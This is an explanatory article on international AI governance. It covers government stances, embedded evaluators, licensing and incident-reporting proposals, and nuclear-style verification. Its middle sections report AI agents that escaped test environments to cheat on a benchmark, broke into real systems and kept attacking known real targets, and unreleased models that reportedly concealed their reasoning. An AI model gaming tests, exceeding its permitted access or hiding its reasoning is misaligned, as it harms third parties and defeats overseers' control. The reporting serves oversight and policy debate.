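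The critics are right about the text. Macron's reply depends on laws that other countries have not passed. But a common reporting format would be useful even without penalties, as long as companies adopted it.

In the same interview, Macron made a more specific promise about testing for child safety. He said that companies would accept "the principle of a pre-audit and a pre-certification", meaning that someone would study a model before children could use it. A separate charter, which OpenAI, Anthropic and others were expected to sign, was also to cover independent evaluations and access to data about the companies' models. Governments and companies may find it easier to agree on checks for children's products because they reveal fewer military or commercial secrets than tests of hacking ability.

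### What each government wants

The United States still takes part in international work on AI. It belongs to the International Network, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and sent Bessent to Macron's meeting. But it has avoided texts that other governments could use to demand limits on American companies. This fits Vance's argument about growth and Kratsios's rejection of global governance.

China has signed broad declarations, including those from Bletchley, Paris (2025) and New Delhi. It has not signed the Bletchley testing statement, the Seoul pledge on institutes, the Call for Control or the Paris Call. The Chinese government says the UN should lead on AI governance. Reuters reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025 and warned that a few countries and companies could otherwise monopolise the technology.

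China makes its own companies pass a security assessment before they launch most public chatbots, but it has not agreed to let foreign governments take part in such checks.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a direct channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

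The incident channel may be more useful than the disagreement over names suggests. If an American company's AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. The two governments could warn each other about such incidents without revealing how their countries' models work. As announced, the arrangement does not let either government test the other country's models.

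The European Union has gone furthest in law, and von der Leyen signed the Call for Control on the Commission's behalf. But its leaders worry about falling behind. At a meeting on 2 December, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Macron told the same meeting that Europeans had "no other choice" but to speed up, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026).

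A government can want both faster AI development at home and stricter testing, but its interests may change if that development succeeds. European states can easily demand access to frontier models while nearly all of those models are foreign. If Mistral AI built one of the most capable models in the world, France would have its own secrets to protect from other countries' testers.

Britain supports common standards but signed neither of the autumn declarations at first. Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the November meeting and offered the expertise of UK AISI, Libnanews reported. He also wants to promote international standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The British government is not known to have given a reason for not signing. Ministers may have preferred not to sign a text that Washington had declined, only a month after securing renewed access to American models, but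 this is a guess.

Japan took a similar position. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for more technical exchanges on evaluating risks but said countries could monitor models in different ways. On this view, testers in Tokyo and London could use the same method while their governments attached different consequences to the result.

Many developing countries are more concerned about access to AI and the skills to use it. The Paris statement of 2025, which Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Rwanda and Cambodia all signed, called for urgent action to "narrow the inequalities" between countries and help developing ones build their capacity. The Call for Control accepted part of this argument. It called for stronger oversight without "widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and Kenya and South Africa signed it.

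This could become a fair exchange, in which poorer countries support testing rules and richer ones pay for expertise and share results. But the Call includes no money for this and does not specify who would provide the "trusted evaluation". A country that still lacks reliable electricity or computing power may reasonably wait for a firmer offer before assigning its few specialists to frontier safety.

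### Why agreement gets harder

A government can support a scientific report without committing to any particular policy. Agreeing on a common test method is a slightly larger commitment, because it becomes harder for a government or company to choose a measurement that makes its own model look good, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to run the test.

The International Network has made some progress on methods, but only two of its ten members, Canada and France, signed the Paris Call at first. Signatories promise to publish their results in the new common format. Britain and the United States, the members with the most testing experience, have therefore not made that promise, though they could still adopt the format informally. Without their findings, the public repository would lack much of the best independent evidence on American models.

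Access is harder to agree on because the countries where developers are based may see an unreleased model as a military advantage as well as a commercial product, and other countries want it too. The White House request to hold models back from Britain showed that even a formal agreement does not guarantee an ally access. Neither autumn declaration solves this problem. The Call for Control asks companies to admit "qualified evaluators", and the Paris Call refers to independent experts. A private firm hired by the developer could meet either description, even if no foreign government ever saw the model.

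Verification would require states to trust inspectors they may regard as spies. If the United States and China agreed not to release models above a certain level of hacking ability, each would want to check the other's most advanced models, including ones kept for internal use. Inspectors might need to see a model's weights, the records of its training or the data centre where it runs. The same access could help them copy the model or find weaknesses in the systems around it. Without that access, each side could suspect the other of hiding its best model.

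The 20 states that signed the Call for Control were willing to consider an institution that would "enable verification". The countries with the most to reveal to foreign inspectors did not sign, and most of those that did have little to reveal because they have no frontier developer.

Governments have been least willing to share the power to stop a release. EU members have shared it within their own market by giving the European Commission powers under the AI Act. They already had common courts and decades of shared regulation, which the United States and China lack. The Paris Call promises a way to interrupt a model but leaves the developer in control of it. Under the Call for Control, an international institution could call governments together when a model crossed a threshold. No common threshold exists yet, and the developer could release the model while the governments were still meeting.

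## Would mandatory tests or an international agency close the gaps?

A compulsory test before release would probably have prevented little of the known harm that AI agents did in 2026, because most of it happened while developers were still training or testing their models. The main proposals since then would let outsiders examine models earlier, give governments more power to require access, or create an international body to set standards and keep records.

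### What the agents did

OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it was an internal research model whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent getting online without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how serious the behaviour was, and testing resumed. OpenAI's security alerts flagged the agents only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

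The agents were trying to cheat on a very hard test, but the break-in did not raise their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answers but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found them.

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

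OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

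The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself otherwise. An unreleased research model broke in, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

### What a check at release would have caught

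OpenAI's research model had no release date, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 reached customers, and a government tester might have noticed that Opus 4.7 carried on against real targets. But if the public safeguards would have blocked this behaviour, as Anthropic said, the tester would have needed a version without them to see it.

The behaviour was also rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who did 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of seeing it. The rate depends on the faulty network as well as the models, so it is a poor guide to how often Claude would do this elsewhere. Still, a developer runs far more tests than any outsider can repeat in the weeks before a launch, and many of the accidents will happen in the developer's own runs.

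Internal deployment leaves a similar gap. A company may use a new model to write code and do research for months before selling it, or may never sell it at all. Business Standard relayed an Axios report that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more capable than the public ones, and that some had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

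Outsiders can examine companies' internal models if the companies agree. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, and no launch depended on the result. A law could require the same exercise at fixed intervals, which would remove the incentive to delay a release to put off a test.

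### Tests that need containment

A law requiring more tests would also create more opportunities for accidents, because testers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. UK AISI has the same problem as the companies. It found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in one of its own exercises.

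Anthropic concluded that a test environment needs the same security as any other system running a powerful model, even if everything inside it is fictional, and that this applies to outside suppliers too. A testing law would therefore need rules for testers as well as developers, such as checking the network before each test and watching the agents during it, neither of which Anthropic had done well enough to notice the open connection.

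A model isolated from the internet may behave differently from one that can reach it, and some dangerous abilities only show up online. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international research agenda, includes secure infrastructure for evaluations among its topics. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the known damage from the escapes as limited, but predicts that computer security will take years to become strong enough for reliable containment, while AI capabilities advance much faster.

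### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see a model during training and internal use, long before a release test.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

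Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in mid-October, is more independent. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

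OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it. They will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. They cannot publish anything they learn only from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

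Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The published terms support his argument. OpenAI gives each team "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs, which is narrower access than an employee has. OpenAI called this a first phase, so it may still widen that access.

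Critics also doubt that such small teams can do the job. Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that big banks have teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

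But small teams have already found real problems. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research done by AI did not adequately support its conclusion. That summer, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found several weaknesses in its monitoring of agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

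Anthropic's comparison with banks is weaker on legal authority than on the number of examiners. A bank can't ask its examiner to leave, because the examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is in the building at Anthropic's invitation. If a law required access and let a regulator choose the evaluators, the arrangement would survive a dispute over an embarrassing finding. The law would also need to address the companies' main worry, reported by Reuters, that evaluators could take secrets to a rival.

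Embedded evaluators could also investigate accidents. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices to study the Hugging Face incident. METR has since argued that a thorough investigation needs much more. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

### Confidential notice to a regulator

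In a paper published in November, Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, proposed that governments stop relying on companies' goodwill to learn about dangerous models. He argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model makes the world more dangerous even before anyone commits a crime with it, so the regulator should be told before release. According to Biometric Update's summary, a developer would have to notify the regulator confidentially, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access. These duties would apply only if the model had serious cyber ability and a foreseeable set of systems would be exposed to it.

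Requiring notice would cost little and would spare most small developers, since a company with a weak model would have nothing to report. It would also give agencies time to warn hospitals or banks. But a regulator that can only receive notice can't stop anything. Fusco would probably accept this limit, since he intends notice as a preventive layer and explicitly not as a licence. A government could also combine notice with powers it already has.

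Timing is a harder problem, because a rule requiring developers to notify regulators before release would not have covered OpenAI's research model. It would be better to require notice when a developer's own tests first show the dangerous ability, whether or not the developer plans to sell the model. The regulator would then depend on the developer to run those tests honestly, though embedded evaluators could check that it did.

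### Compulsory tests and licences

In June 2026, Amodei called for compulsory tests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. He compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before they carry passengers.

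Many people suspect that large developers want such rules because small rivals can't afford them. According to Lawfare, Amodei responds to this concern by proposing to exempt small companies, as California and New York do through revenue limits. Start-ups dispute that these exemptions spare them, possibly because a large developer can pass its own obligations on to smaller companies that build products with its models.

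A revenue limit is also a poor measure of danger, since a small company could train a model that is very capable in one field. It would be fairer for the government to test any model above a capability threshold and pay for the test. Large companies would lose most of their advantage in being able to afford compliance, though small companies would still lose some time to testing.

A licensing agency would also have to make a yes-or-no decision from uncertain evidence. Testers cannot prove that a model is safe by failing for a few weeks to make it behave dangerously, and the agency would come under pressure to approve it anyway. Aviation regulators face similar uncertainty and still do useful work, partly because they investigate every serious accident and change the rules afterwards. But developers can update a model every few weeks, far more often than aircraft designs change, so an AI licence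 would have to specify which changes require a new test.

European officials see less need for new powers. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). She is largely right about models on sale in Europe, where the Commission can demand access and order their withdrawal. Her claim is weaker for a research model in California, because the Act doesn't cover such models before they reach the market. An agent that escapes while one is being tested can still break into a European company.

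### Market access as leverage

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can set conditions for selling AI in their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed in October that middle powers do this jointly. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their plan, which would bring together EU members and countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa. A company could sell in their combined markets only if its models had passed pre-release tests and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a common system for reporting incidents.

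A developer can withhold a model from one small country without losing much, but few companies could give up the markets of India, Japan and the European Union at once. The US government might retaliate, though, and a country that relies on American models for its hospitals and offices would lose more from a withdrawal than the developer would.

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that pursuing leverage and global governance is unrealistic. He wants safety advocates in these countries to work on using AI well at home, where he thinks they can achieve more. This advice is sensible for a country acting alone, but less convincing for the European Union, whose rules on foreign developers are already in force. A shared condition could begin there, with other countries accepting the European test instead of creating their own.

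Even a successful bloc would have no hold over research models that companies never sell.

### A body for containment and incidents

On 13 October, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published an open letter on this gap. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* lists three recommendations. Organisations that develop or test models able to hack should cut them off from outside networks by default (*air-gapping*). Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models internet access. Developers should have to report containment failures to this body, which would record and eventually publish them.

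The proposal would apply to a model from its first test, whether or not anyone planned to release it. It would also replace a poor source of information, the OECD's incident monitor. The monitor already has an entry on Anthropic's breaches, but AI wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view (OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026)). Such a monitor also can't include incidents that companies keep quiet. Two of Anthropic's victims did not know they had been attacked, so without a duty to report, perhaps nobody else would have found out.

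Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. There is good evidence for the first claim. Anthropic described its own breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what people intend. The letter also calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as reported in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

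The OpenAI incident fits LeCun's description less well. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Its agents broke through working barriers in order to cheat, whereas Anthropic's models went through an open connection. But if LeCun were right about every incident, the case for containment standards would be stronger, because engineers know how to write standards for engineering failures. His view is mainly an argument against more drastic measures, such as a halt to development.

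The letter has no legal force, and the companies would have to accept some embarrassment. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed it, compared the idea to how the aviation industry learns from every crash. According to the news site Arab48, he told Australia's public broadcaster that countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations. That makes it easier to agree on sharing reports than on a common licence. Industry leaders may also support part of the proposal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for an international standards body for new models, and Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella endorsed the idea (6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

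### Could inspectors check AI as they check uranium?

Standards and incident reports still rely on honesty. On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for verification.

The IAEA's inspectors check that a country has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The operator of a nuclear plant must keep records of its material, and the inspectors compare those records with what they find. They count and weigh items, measure radiation, and take samples for a laboratory. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so inspectors know roughly how much missing material matters.

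Nuclear inspectors get their rights from treaties. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept checks on all their nuclear material. At first, inspectors mostly visited sites governments had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets them visit undeclared places in countries that accept it, usually with 24 hours' notice. A test at release has much the same weakness as those early inspections, since the tester sees only the model the company presents.

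| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector can measure | Weight, radiation, composition | Number, location, power use | File size and digital fingerprint |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No, and few factories make the best ones | Yes, quickly and without a trace |
| How hard is it to hide? | Hard at industrial scale | Hard in a large cluster, easier in small ones | Very easy |
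| What the measurement leaves open | Whether there is more elsewhere | What the chips are computing | What the model can do |

Weights are much harder to control than plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Inspectors can still compare digital fingerprints of the weights to confirm that the model in use is exactly the one that testers examined, but they would need to trust the computer that calculates the fingerprints.

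Chips are a better target for inspection. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. The centre performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so it would need about 29 days to reach 10^26, California's threshold for a frontier model. An inspector who knows the number of chips can work out the largest model the centre could have trained in a given time, but can't tell from the count alone whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

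*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty based on this idea. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and checked compliance by tracking AI chips and how people use them. The coalition would also restrict research that could make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admit that governments do not yet have the political will for this. Better training methods could also undermine the treaty by letting developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

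The nuclear system has a political flaw that an AI agency might inherit. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. The United States and China would be in a similar position on AI, and an agency that inspected only other countries would have little to inspect. The IAEA also can't force a government to comply. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the same five countries have a veto. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following month and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given years of valuable warning but could not stop the test.

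### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. The history of the IAEA partly supports this, since governments agreed on wider inspections after the discovery in Iraq. The response to the 2026 Hugging Face break-in is harder to interpret. Companies gave evaluators access and leaders signed declarations, but no group of states agreed on a binding new rule. Either the harm was too small to count as a crisis, or a crisis is not enough when the most powerful governments want different things.

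A crisis is also a bad time to design an inspection system. Frightened governments may choose whatever is ready, so it helps to have a tested method for reporting incidents or counting chips beforehand. Some of that preparation has begun. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting Singapore's proposed convention. The same day, António Guterres called on UN members to develop a common framework within a year for managing AI risks, including independent oversight of advanced models. The General Assembly will discuss responsible AI at an informal meeting on 15 December.
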